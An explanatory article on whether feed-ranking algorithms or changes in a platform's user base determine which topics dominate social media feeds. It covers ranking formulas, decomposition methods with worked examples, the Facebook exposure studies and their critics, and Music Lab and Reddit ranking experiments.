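# Do recommender algorithms or the makeup of the user base decide which topics people attend to?

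## What decides which topics appear in a feed?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). The oldest kind, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders posts for each user, often including posts from accounts the user does not follow. Twitter first applied machine learning to its home feed in 2016 (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has since written, in a post that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, that the main feed on every major app consists mostly of posts from accounts people never decided to follow. TikTok worked that way from launch, and he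 dates the switch to 2016 for YouTube, 2020 and 2021 for Instagram, and 2023 for X and for Meta's text app Threads.

The topics in these feeds vary over time and between platforms. Politics may have a topic share (its fraction of posts, views or viewing time) of a tenth one year and a fifth the next, or dominate one platform and barely appear on another. The topics may change because the platform altered its ranking, because its user composition changed (different people use it, or the same people in different proportions), or because the news changed what everybody posts.

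### From publication to screen

Suppose someone publishes a photo of a sick tomato plant. The photo joins the inventory, which is all the posts the platform could show a user at that moment. On Twitter in 2023, the inventory held hundreds of millions of posts, according to Carlos Grajales, a statistician writing in the magazine Significance. No platform can score that many posts each time somebody opens the app, so it first runs a fast search for candidates, called retrieval. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code X released in 2025 gathers about 1,700 candidates per request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the others are posts that resemble the user's past interests. In the version X (2026) describes, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second model does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose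 numbers match best. The tomato photo can therefore reach a stranger whose history looks like a gardener's.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts. The 2025 code also removes all posts older than 48 hours, which keeps the feed close to current events however the remaining posts are ranked.

For each surviving candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, and so on through a list of about fifteen actions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

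score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post carry negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives Twitter's positive weights in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a viewer would like a photo of tomatoes with probability 0.24, reply to it with probability 0.01 and repost it with probability 0.02. The photo's score is 0.5 × 0.24 + 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.02, or 0.275. For an argument about income tax, the same viewer's probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.005, in the same order, which give a score of 0.42. The tax post ranks higher, although the viewer is twelve times as likely to like the photo.

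In August 2026, X published new weights that lowered the reply weight to 5.0. The table shows the example recalculated with that reply weight and the other two weights unchanged. It also shows the result under the old weights for a less argumentative viewer, whose chance of replying to the tax post is 0.01.

| Case | Tomato photo | Tax argument | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer, reply weight 13.5 | 0.275 | 0.42 | Tax |
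| First viewer, reply weight 5.0 | 0.19 | 0.165 | Tomatoes |
| Less argumentative viewer, reply weight 13.5 | 0.275 | 0.15 | Tomatoes |

Someone looking only at the top of the feed would see the same change in the last two rows, even though the platform changed its formula in one and the audience changed in the other.

Scores determine only the order of posts, so multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its reach by the same amount. When Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that their reach might have grown by less than a factor of two or by more than four. The system also adjusts scores after adding them up. By default, the 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does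 not follow the account, and a reply's score by 0.5625. Final filters remove spam and violent material, and the system adds advertisements. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes much the same sequence at LinkedIn, which retrieves posts, predicts actions, combines the predictions using weights, and then applies business rules.

Almost none of these steps require the system to know what a post is about. Bekavac and Mayer found 32 topic categories in the 2025 code, which used them only for metrics and logging. X's 2026 release adds a topic-based source of candidate posts and takes account of the topics users follow. Still, a topic's share of the feed is largely a by-product. It grows when posts on the topic attract the actions that carry large weights, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs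 the published code, so this account is more certain for the design than for the feed on any given day.

### Where users enter

Users write the posts, choose whom to follow, and supply the behaviour that ranking models learn from. LinkedIn's engineers trained their ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updated it every day. If many football fans leave a platform that updates its model this way, the predictions can shift within days even though no engineer has changed the formula.

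The topics in a feed depend on users' habits as well as their interests. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers on Instagram's feed, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer rather than the post. For a habitual liker, the "like" term is large for every candidate post, so it makes up more of each post's total score, and topics that attract likes should rank somewhat higher. If a platform gained likers and lost commenters, the topics in its feeds might change even if its ranking weights stayed the same.

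Even the weights depend partly on the audience. Meta tunes Instagram's weights in live experiments against a few company-wide metrics, so the values it keeps depend on how current users respond. However, Chen and colleagues note that engineers can add a new term to the formula within hours and remove it just as fast, whereas the makeup of an audience usually takes longer to change.

### Two explanations

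On one account, ranking decides which topics appear. Li and Gao distinguish predicting what a user will do from setting the value of each action, which is a judgement by the platform. Nothing about the audience requires one reply to count as much as 27 likes. If the platform changes these weights, other topics rise, as in the second row of the table.

Some evidence suggests that what appears in a feed can differ from what people care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The study scored values rather than topics, so it is only indirect evidence about what decides which topics appear.

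The rival explanation is that ranking reflects what a platform's users already want. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on a model that learns relevance from what each user liked, replied to and shared. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns lie in users' behaviour. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a similar objection to audits that use automated accounts. If algorithms reflect preferences learned from millions of people, the objection goes, researchers cannot claim that an algorithm amplifies a kind of content without first controlling for how users behave.

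The dispute is partly over the word "wants". The Stanford researchers found that people engage more readily with posts they disagree with. The feed gave those users what they wanted if wanting something means reacting to it, but not if it means valuing it. An advocate of the audience explanation can accept the finding and argue that the users' replies show what they wanted.

The algorithm and the user base also affect each other. What the platform shows users influences what they click, and their clicks influence what it shows next. News can change both at once. On 6 November 2024, as the result of the US presidential election became known, users deactivated more than 281,000 X accounts, over half of them outside the United States. Grajales attributed X's longer decline mainly to changes in the algorithm that people disliked. If he is right, a change in ranking altered the audience, and a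 comparison of X's topics before and after that autumn would combine the effects of the ranking, the audience and the election. To separate the effects of ranking and audience, researchers have to hold one fixed while the other varies, either by experiment or by calculation.

### Exposure, attention and posting

Studies differ in whether they measure a topic's prominence by exposure, attention, or posting. Exposure is what appears on a user's screen. Attention is what the user does with it, such as watching, clicking, replying, or later naming the subject as important. Posting is what users publish, and it can rise even if nobody sees the posts. The dispute over TikTok hashtags, for example, is based on post counts.

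Ranking directly affects only what people are shown. Its effect on their attention depends on the person, and platforms measure attention imperfectly. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is awaiting test results. The results are good and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or to check whether it is true, and platforms can't reliably tell which from watch time alone.

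A post's topic is different from its stance, the side it takes. Two posts about immigration can take opposite sides, so a feed could swing from left to right while its share of political posts stayed the same. Topic also differs from the type of source, since a newspaper may cover football and a politician may post holiday pictures. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but this result concerns politicians' accounts and does not show whether users saw more posts about tax or fewer about war. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) compared feeds on X and measured the share of political posts separately from their left–right balance and toxicity. However, "political" is still a single, very broad topic.

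### More than what?

An algorithm amplifies a topic when it gives the topic more exposure than it would otherwise have had. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical treatment of how platforms distribute attention, points out that this presupposes a baseline, and that it is unclear what the baseline should be. Suppose politics fills 20% of a user's ranked feed. Ranking has doubled the share of politics if the baseline is posts from accounts the user follows (10% politics), quadrupled it if the baseline is everything published on the platform (5%), and cut it by a third if the baseline is what similar users choose to read (30%).

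Most researchers use a chronological feed as the baseline. It is a sensible baseline because real people use it and a platform can assign users to it at random. Twitter kept a randomised control group that included nearly two million daily active accounts on such a feed, and Huszár and colleagues measured amplification against that group.

But a chronological feed has biases of its own. An account that posts forty times a day takes up twenty times the space of one that posts twice, so subjects with busy accounts, such as breaking news or live sport, get a large share. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) calculates an account's amplification by subtracting its posts in users' chronological timelines from its posts in their ranked ones, and acknowledges that the chronological timeline is open to spam. By that measure, a ranking that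 only limited how many posts it showed from a prolific account would appear to suppress that account. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In the model, an account's visibility grew less than proportionally with its posting, and switching Twitter to a chronological feed would have removed that damping.

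The two kinds of feed usually also differ in which posts they can show. X's For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and its Following feed does not, so a difference between them combines the effects of ordering and of a wider pool of posts. According to a report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), X began ranking the Following feed by algorithm in November 2025, which makes it a less useful baseline. This change doesn't affect earlier comparisons, including the one by Morosini and colleagues in November 2024.

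### Changing the ranking, or asking it to change

The answer matters because the usual remedies change how posts are ranked. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. People who choose that version should see less of a topic if ranking was filling their feeds with it, but they may see as much as before, or more, if it was there because the accounts they follow post about it all day.

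Platforms have begun to let users name topics directly. Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people see and edit a list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity. Instagram tested the tool on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook added a version in October 2026 that accepts requests in plain language. On Threads, users can make a request to the algorithm in a public post, and it applies for three days (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

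These controls are weaker than they look. On Facebook, Meta combines a user's written request with the signals it already has, and TikTok tells users that its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely. Trattner wants researchers to test whether an excluded topic gradually returns. The controls also make it harder to separate the user's influence from the algorithm's, because when a user asks for less politics and the ranking changes in response, both contribute to the drop in exposure.

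## How can a change in topics be divided between ranking and audience?

Demographers have long faced this kind of problem. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of any given age die more often there. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into one part due to the mix of people and another due to the rates within each group. Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version in 1973, which researchers still use to study pay gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, showed that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one, for yes-or-no outcomes and people sorted into categories. Topic shares fit that case, since each post a user sees either concerns politics or doesn't. Kitagawa's method needs only group totals, so a platform could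 publish the figures without releasing anyone's browsing history.

### Splitting the change into three parts

A platform's topic share is a weighted average. Sort the users into groups that do not overlap. Each group has a weight, w, which is its fraction of all the posts people view on the platform, and an exposure, e, which is the fraction of the posts its members see that concern the topic. Then

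topic share = sum over groups of (w × e)

The weights are based on amount of viewing rather than number of people. Somebody who scrolls for three hours a day adds more to a group's weight than somebody who visits once a week, so the weights can change without anyone joining or leaving.

Now compare two dates. Let w and e stand for the earlier values, and Δw and Δe for the changes since then. A group's contribution goes from w × e to (w + Δw) × (e + Δe). Multiplying out the brackets, subtracting the original w × e and adding up the groups gives

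change in topic share = sum of (Δw × e) + sum of (w × Δe) + sum of (Δw × Δe)

The composition effect, the sum of (Δw × e), is how far the topic share would have moved if the audience had shifted but each group had kept seeing what it saw before. The within-group effect, the sum of (w × Δe), is how far the share would have moved if the audience had stayed the same and only the groups' exposures had changed. The last sum is the interaction, which appears when the groups that grew or shrank also had a change in exposure.

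The weights always add up to 100%, so when one group's weight rises, the combined weight of the others falls by the same amount. A composition effect therefore requires the groups to differ in what they see. If a platform showed everyone the same amount of politics, changes in its audience could not produce a composition effect.

Suppose a platform has two groups of users, with these weights and exposures to politics:

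| Group | Weight before | Weight after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically interested users | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Other users | 70% | 50% | 10% | 15% |

Politics starts at 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10, or 22% of everything people see, and ends at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 15, or 42.5%. The rise of 20.5 points divides as follows:

- composition: 0.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 points
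- within-group: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points
- interaction: 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points

### Who gets the interaction?

The three points of interaction arose only because more users interested in politics joined while the platform was also showing such users more politics. An analyst who wants only two parts must add these points to one of them, and here that choice determines which part is larger. Adding them to composition brings it to 11 points and leaves 9.5, or 46% of the rise, for the within-group part. Adding them to the within-group part brings it to 12.5 points, or 61%, and leaves 8 for composition.

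Each choice amounts to an assumption about which change came first. If the audience changes first, politics rises from 22% to 30%, and the new exposures then add 12.5 points. If the exposures change first, politics rises to 31.5%, and the new audience then adds 11 points. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the economist Biewen's argument for keeping the interaction separate, and illustrates it with instant coffee. A cup requires both powder and water, but a two-part split would credit the pleasure of drinking it to only one of them, depending on which went into the cup first.

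In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) kept the interaction separate when they studied 9.4 million American job advertisements. They examined why advertised jobs had come to contain fewer tasks that generative AI can speed up. Employers might have been advertising fewer jobs of the kinds that involve many such tasks (a composition effect) or rewriting the jobs they still advertised (a within-group effect). From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, rewriting for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. Rewriting would account for only 48% even if the whole interaction were added to it, so the mix of jobs is the larger effect however the interaction is assigned, unlike in the platform example.

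Kitagawa's two-part version avoids choosing an order by averaging the earlier and later values. This splits the interaction equally, giving 9.5 points to composition and 11 to the within-group part. The equal split is a convention, although records taken at short intervals can sometimes justify it. Vaupel and Canudas Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, divided the rate of change at each moment into two parts. The interaction is the product of two changes, and over a day or an hour both are so small that their product is negligible. Adding up daily splits therefore reflects the order in which the changes happened, so no order has to be assumed. If the audience and the exposures in the example moved steadily and in step, the totals would be Kitagawa's 9.5 and 11. If the audience changed in spring and the exposures in autumn, they would be 8 for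 composition and 12.5 for the within-group part.

The choice of reference group can reverse the direction of an effect. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) used the regression version to compare deaths among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality. With men as the reference, the same differences subtracted 0.7 points, although this figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, the researchers found at least one sign reversal in 27 subsets using linear regression and in 76 using a pretrained neural network. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5%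 level. The researchers recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

A feed can produce the same reversal. Suppose young users' share of viewing grows from 40% to 60%, while football falls from 20% to 10% of what they see and rises from 10% to 20% of what everyone else sees. Football's overall share stays at 14%, so the total shows none of these changes. The shift towards young users adds two percentage points to football's share when calculated with the old exposures, but subtracts two when calculated with the new ones.

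### Drawing the groups

The split also depends on how finely the analyst groups users. In the earlier example, the politically interested group's exposure to politics rose from 50% to 70%. That group may have started as an even mix of casual followers, who saw 30% politics, and enthusiasts, who saw 70%, and ended with only enthusiasts. Its average would then have risen by 20 points even if no enthusiast's feed had changed. If the analyst treats casual followers and enthusiasts as separate groups, the composition effect grows from 8 points to 18 of the same overall 20.5-point rise.

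Age and country, which platforms often know, only roughly indicate people's interests, so a split based on them will tend to miss changes of this sort and count them as within-group changes. Sorting people by what they click is more precise but has a worse problem, because ranking influences clicks. A user who has been shown political content for a month may start to look politically interested, and the calculation would then count an effect of the algorithm as a change in the audience. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), researchers at Facebook raised a similar concern about inferring people's politics from their behaviour, which may itself result from their friends' posts and their use of the site. Using interests recorded before the period begins, such as in a survey, avoids this problem, but these aren't available for people who join later.

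### The within-group effect and the effect of ranking

The within-group effect is easy to mistake for the effect of ranking because it is the part of the calculation that includes ranking, but it also includes much else. If the later date falls in an election campaign, people post more about politics and take more interest in it, so their exposure to it can rise even if the ranking formula stays the same.

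The composition effect also misses some of the audience's influence. The politically interested users who arrived in the example write posts and replies. Other users see some of those posts, and the ranking model learns from the replies. The newcomers may therefore be responsible for part of the rise from 10% to 15% among everybody else, which the calculation counts as within-group. Conversely, the composition effect can include some of the ranking's influence, since a ranking that favours politics may have attracted the newcomers.

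*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) interprets a split like this causally, as the effect of an intervention that sets the distribution of the explanatory variables. The interpretation is valid only under certain conditions. On a platform, the matching intervention would keep politically interested users at 30% of viewing and leave everything else unchanged. That seems hard to do on a live network, because keeping people out also keeps out their posts.

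Changing the ranking is more practical. What isolates its effect is a comparison of two rankings with the same users and the same inventory:

effect of ranking = topic share under the new ranking − topic share under the old one

One person can't use both rankings at the same time, so in practice a platform assigns users to the rankings at random, which makes the two sets of users alike on average. Suppose the platform in the example did this at the later date, and that under the old ranking politically interested users saw 62% politics and other users 14%. The overall share under the old ranking would be 38%. The new ranking would then have added only 4.5 of the 12.5 points in the within-group part. News, changed interests and the newcomers' posts would account for the other 8.

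The 4.5-point effect is specific to that audience. With the earlier audience, which had fewer politically interested users, the same change in ranking would have added only 3.1 points. The researchers would also have to define "the old ranking" on a platform that retrains its models every day. If they keep the old formula but let the model learn from current behaviour, the effects of anything it has learned since are attributed to the audience. Those effects are attributed to the new ranking instead if the researchers also freeze the old model.

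### From friends' posts to clicks

Before outsiders could run such experiments, researchers at Facebook tried to hold the users and inventory fixed by using the company's records. They compared what each person had seen with what that person's friends had shared. The work concerned the political slant of the news people saw, not its topics, but it remains the best-known attempt to compare the algorithm's effect with the user's.

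*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a 2015 article in *Science* by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, people in the United States shared about seven million distinct web links. The researchers trained a classifier to separate hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from soft content, such as sport and travel, and kept only the hard news, which was about 13% of the links. They scored each remaining link by the average politics of the people who shared it. They called a story "cross-cutting" for a liberal if it was shared mostly by conservatives, and vice versa.

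The 226,000 links in the final set gave rise to 3.8 billion occasions on which a user's friend shared one, 903 million on which a link appeared on the user's screen, and 59 million clicks. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, a companion post on the company's research blog, gave the proportion of cross-cutting stories at each stage:

| Hard news | Cross-cutting, for liberals | Cross-cutting, for conservatives |
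|---|---|---|
| Shared by people picked at random | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

In the journal article, the friends' figures are one point higher, at 24% and 35%. In either version, the biggest drop for both groups comes from having friends who share their politics, and this drop is very large for liberals.

The researchers also expressed ranking and clicking as relative risks. Among stories shared by friends, liberals were 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one from their own side, and conservatives were 5% less likely. An 8% gap changes the overall mix very little. If 24 of every 100 stories are cross-cutting and each has 92% of the usual chance of appearing, they make up about 22.5% of the feed. Among the stories they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than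 on one from their own side, and conservatives were 17% less likely. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited people's exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did.

Averaged over both groups, cross-cutting stories made up 29.5% of what friends shared, and 24.9% of what people clicked. For what people saw in the feed, the stage between sharing and clicking, the research blog gives 28.5% and the company's press announcement (Facebook (2015)) gives 28.9%. Ranking therefore lowered the cross-cutting share by one percentage point by the blog's figure and 0.6 by the announcement's, a discrepancy that matters because the effect is so small.

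### Objections to comparing the stages

On the day the article appeared, Nathan Jurgenson, a social media theorist who worked for Snapchat, pointed out in The Society Pages that its conclusion held only for conservatives. Among liberals, ranking had the larger effect, 8% compared with 6%.

Christian Sandvig, of the University of Michigan, argued in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that ranking and choice cannot be traded off against each other, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. A critic quoted in Fortune (2015) likened the comparison to asking about the trans fats in a restaurant's new french fries and hearing that its hamburgers have always contained them too. The two filters compound, so a liberal who is 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story, and then 6% less likely to click on it, is about 14% less likely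 to reach it. For a conservative the figure is about 21%.

The stages can be compared even though one follows the other. A more serious problem is that they do not separate the algorithm from the user. According to the research blog, what people see depends on how long they scroll as well as on ranking, so the ranking stage includes some of the user's behaviour. It also misses some of the algorithm's effect. People click less on links lower down the feed, and Bakshy and colleagues corrected for this before estimating the effect of choice. That is a sensible way to measure preference, but ranking controls position, and the ranking stage recorded only whether a link reached the screen. If the algorithm put an opposing article fortieth instead of second, and the user saw it but did not click because it was so low, the lost click would count towards neither figure.

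Facebook's friend recommendations help determine whose posts reach the inventory, so friends are not purely a matter of choice either. Messing, one of the three researchers, later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the 2015 conclusion had ignored the possible influence of these recommendations.

There was also a dispute about who was in the study. Sandvig calculated that it covered about 4% of Facebook's users, because only 9% stated their politics and fewer than half of those did so in a form the researchers could interpret. The researchers put it at 25% of a smaller group, active adult users in the United States. Either way, the sample was unusual. The Facebook researchers' follow-up reported that 30.6% of men qualified but only 21.9% of women, and that frequent users were more likely to qualify. People who state their politics may well avoid the other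 side's news more, or seek it out more, than people who don't.

Finally, the study compared the feed with everything a user's friends had shared, and users saw only about a quarter of that. A chronological feed would also have left most of it unseen, and might have left out more or less of the opposing side's news. The figures of 8% and 5% therefore measure the difference between what friends shared and what users saw, not the effect of switching to another ranking. The follow-up paper acknowledged that studying changes to ranking requires experiments or quasi-experiments.

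### The same exercise in 2020

Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues repeated the comparison on a far larger scale in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election. Iyer describes the design in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The data covered 208 million American adults, whose politics the researchers inferred with a model rather than relying on people to state them. The team tracked links to political news posted between September 2020 and February 2021 and kept those shared more than 100 times, which left 640,000 web addresses on 35,000 sites.

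Each link had three audiences. The potential audience was everyone who could have seen it through their friends or the Pages and Groups they followed. The exposed audience was everyone who had it in their feed, and the engaged audience was everyone who clicked on it, reacted to it, commented on it or reshared it. For each audience, González-Bailón and colleagues calculated a segregation index, which runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, when they share none. If the average conservative sees sources with a 70% conservative audience and the average liberal sees sources with a 35% conservative audience, the index is 0.35. The index for exposed audiences was about that high when the team counted by website. It rose from potential to exposed audiences and again to engaged ones, and the team concluded that both the algorithm and users' own sharing and engagement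 increased segregation.

In a letter to Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) disagreed. He pointed out that the increase in segregation from potential to exposed audiences appeared when the team counted by website but vanished overall when it counted by individual web address. Large sites carry material for everybody. Suppose liberals watch one YouTube video and conservatives another. A count by site would show the two groups perfectly mixed, while a count by address would show them completely separate. If ranking then shows fewer YouTube links and more from openly partisan sites, segregation by site rises even though the audience for each item is as divided as before. Messing suggested that something like this might explain the result. The answer depended on how fine the categories were, as it did when users were sorted into groups.

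González-Bailón and David Lazer replied that the overall figure hid opposite effects. When material was counted by address, ranking increased segregation in what users and Pages posted and greatly reduced it in what was posted in Groups. They added that, on a separate measure, audiences clustered more at the political extremes after ranking, whichever way material was counted. Messing accepted that the differences for users and Pages were real but thought them small. The two sides also disagreed about whether an experiment with a chronological feed contradicted the 2023 findings. González-Bailón and Lazer argued that it addressed a different question, because it compared two ways of ordering posts for about 23,000 people, while their own study compared potential and actual audiences across the platform.

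By then both sides agreed that algorithms had partly shaped the potential audience. The supplement to the 2023 paper noted that earlier social and algorithmic selection had determined which accounts people were connected to. So even the address-level comparison covers only the last step in Facebook's influence over what people saw.

### What slant leaves out

Both studies considered only hard or political news and measured which side it favoured. Neither measured whether ranking gave politics more space than sport. The alignment score in the 2015 study may reflect some differences in topic, but it cannot separate them from differences in political slant. Bakshy and colleagues based the score on who shared a story, and liberals and conservatives share stories that differ in both topic and slant.

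Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* had prompted much of this research, distinguished two worries in a response that Gizmodo carried. The first was that algorithms would surround people with views they already held, and the second was that algorithms would push down news about important public subjects. The 2015 study addressed only the first. It found that people clicked on 7% of the hard news that appeared in their feeds. Pariser misread this to mean that only 7% of what people clicked on was hard news, and took it as evidence for the second worry. Testing whether hard news was at a disadvantage would also require the click rate for soft news, and the proportion of hard news among friends' posts and in the feed.

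The 2020 data contain something closer to a topic share. Posts with links to political news made up about 3% of everything American adults shared on Facebook and 3.9% of everything they saw. Ranking could have increased the share of views by about a third, but political news could also take a larger share of views than of posts under a chronological feed, because some posts have much larger audiences than others. A newspaper's Page with a million followers can publish a link once and have it appear in hundreds of thousands of feeds, while a personal photo reaches a few dozen friends.

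## Can ranking alone make the same audience attend to different things?

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to groups so that the audiences were comparable, then shown every group the same items and varied only their order, displayed popularity or both. The first, now a classic, used songs.

### Music Lab

In October 2004, Salganik, Dodds and Watts at Columbia University opened Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Their paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), reported on two runs with 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. In each run, the site assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, who saw the songs in random order without seeing other people's choices. It divided the rest equally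 among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Members of a world could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

In the first run, each visitor to a world saw the songs in a random order on a grid, with the download counts beside them. In the second, the site listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The table combines figures from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads to close to 1 if a single song has them all. Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's share of downloads in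 one world and its share in another.

| Measure | First run (random order) | Second run (most downloaded first) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
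| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

The same kind of audience, choosing from the same 48 songs, produced different hits in different worlds. The average song's share was 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 percentage points between two worlds is large.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where participants couldn't see what others had downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

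A third run kept the popularity-sorted menu of the second but changed the audience. The 2,930 people Salganik and Watts recruited were older, more often male and more international than those in the second run. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second run, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. The songs' average ranks in the second and third runs had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.93 between the first two runs, where the menu changed and the audience was broadly similar.

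These figures seem to favour the audience explanation, because the menu determined how concentrated attention was and the audience determined which songs received it. But each average covers several worlds, and averaging removes most of the luck that would remain on a real platform, which has only one history. The third run also had just two worlds, so its averages were noisier, which would lower the correlation even if tastes were identical. Finally, the sorted menu ranked songs only by the audience's own downloads, so it is unsurprising that on average it reproduced the audience's taste.

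*Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment in which researchers inverted the popularity ranking of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Separating order from popularity

Music Lab did not isolate the effect of song order. In the second run, participants in the worlds saw both a sorted list and download counts, while the independent group saw neither. Comparing the two runs doesn't isolate it either, because they took place one after the other and drew on different parts of the recruiting website. Women made up 36% of participants in the first run and 74% in the second.

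In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) asked people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to vote for the interesting stories in a list of science stories, and varied only the order of the list. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one lower down. Some participants saw the stories with the most votes first, and others saw the most recently voted-for story first. Lerman and Hogg ran each version twice, with separate groups. When the list put the most votes first, the votes for the most appealing quarter of stories showed no detectable correlation between the two groups. When it put the latest vote first, the two groups agreed much more closely, and votes followed the stories' underlying appeal. The ranking rule therefore affected both which stories won and how much the audience's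 preferences influenced the result.

In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014), the same researchers added visible vote counts. These affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. The researchers argued that order alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability in popularity that earlier work had attributed to people copying one another.

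### The same Reddit posts at different ranks

All of those stories were about science. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested a feed with mixed subjects: r/popular, the list of trending posts that Reddit shows to visitors who haven't logged in. They captured five sets of ten posts in July 2025 and made screenshots that rotated the order of each set, so that every post appeared at every rank. They also made versions with and without upvote and comment counts. Each of 585 American Reddit users saw three sets, and had two minutes per set to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. "Attention" here means that choice, as nobody opened or read the posts.

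Participants picked the top post in about 36% of the feeds they saw, and a post in the lower half in about 23% on average. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between posts and between people, placing a post in the lower half rather than first reduced its odds of selection by about 40%. If the decline is treated as steady, each step down reduced the odds by 6.6%. Yet only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named content.

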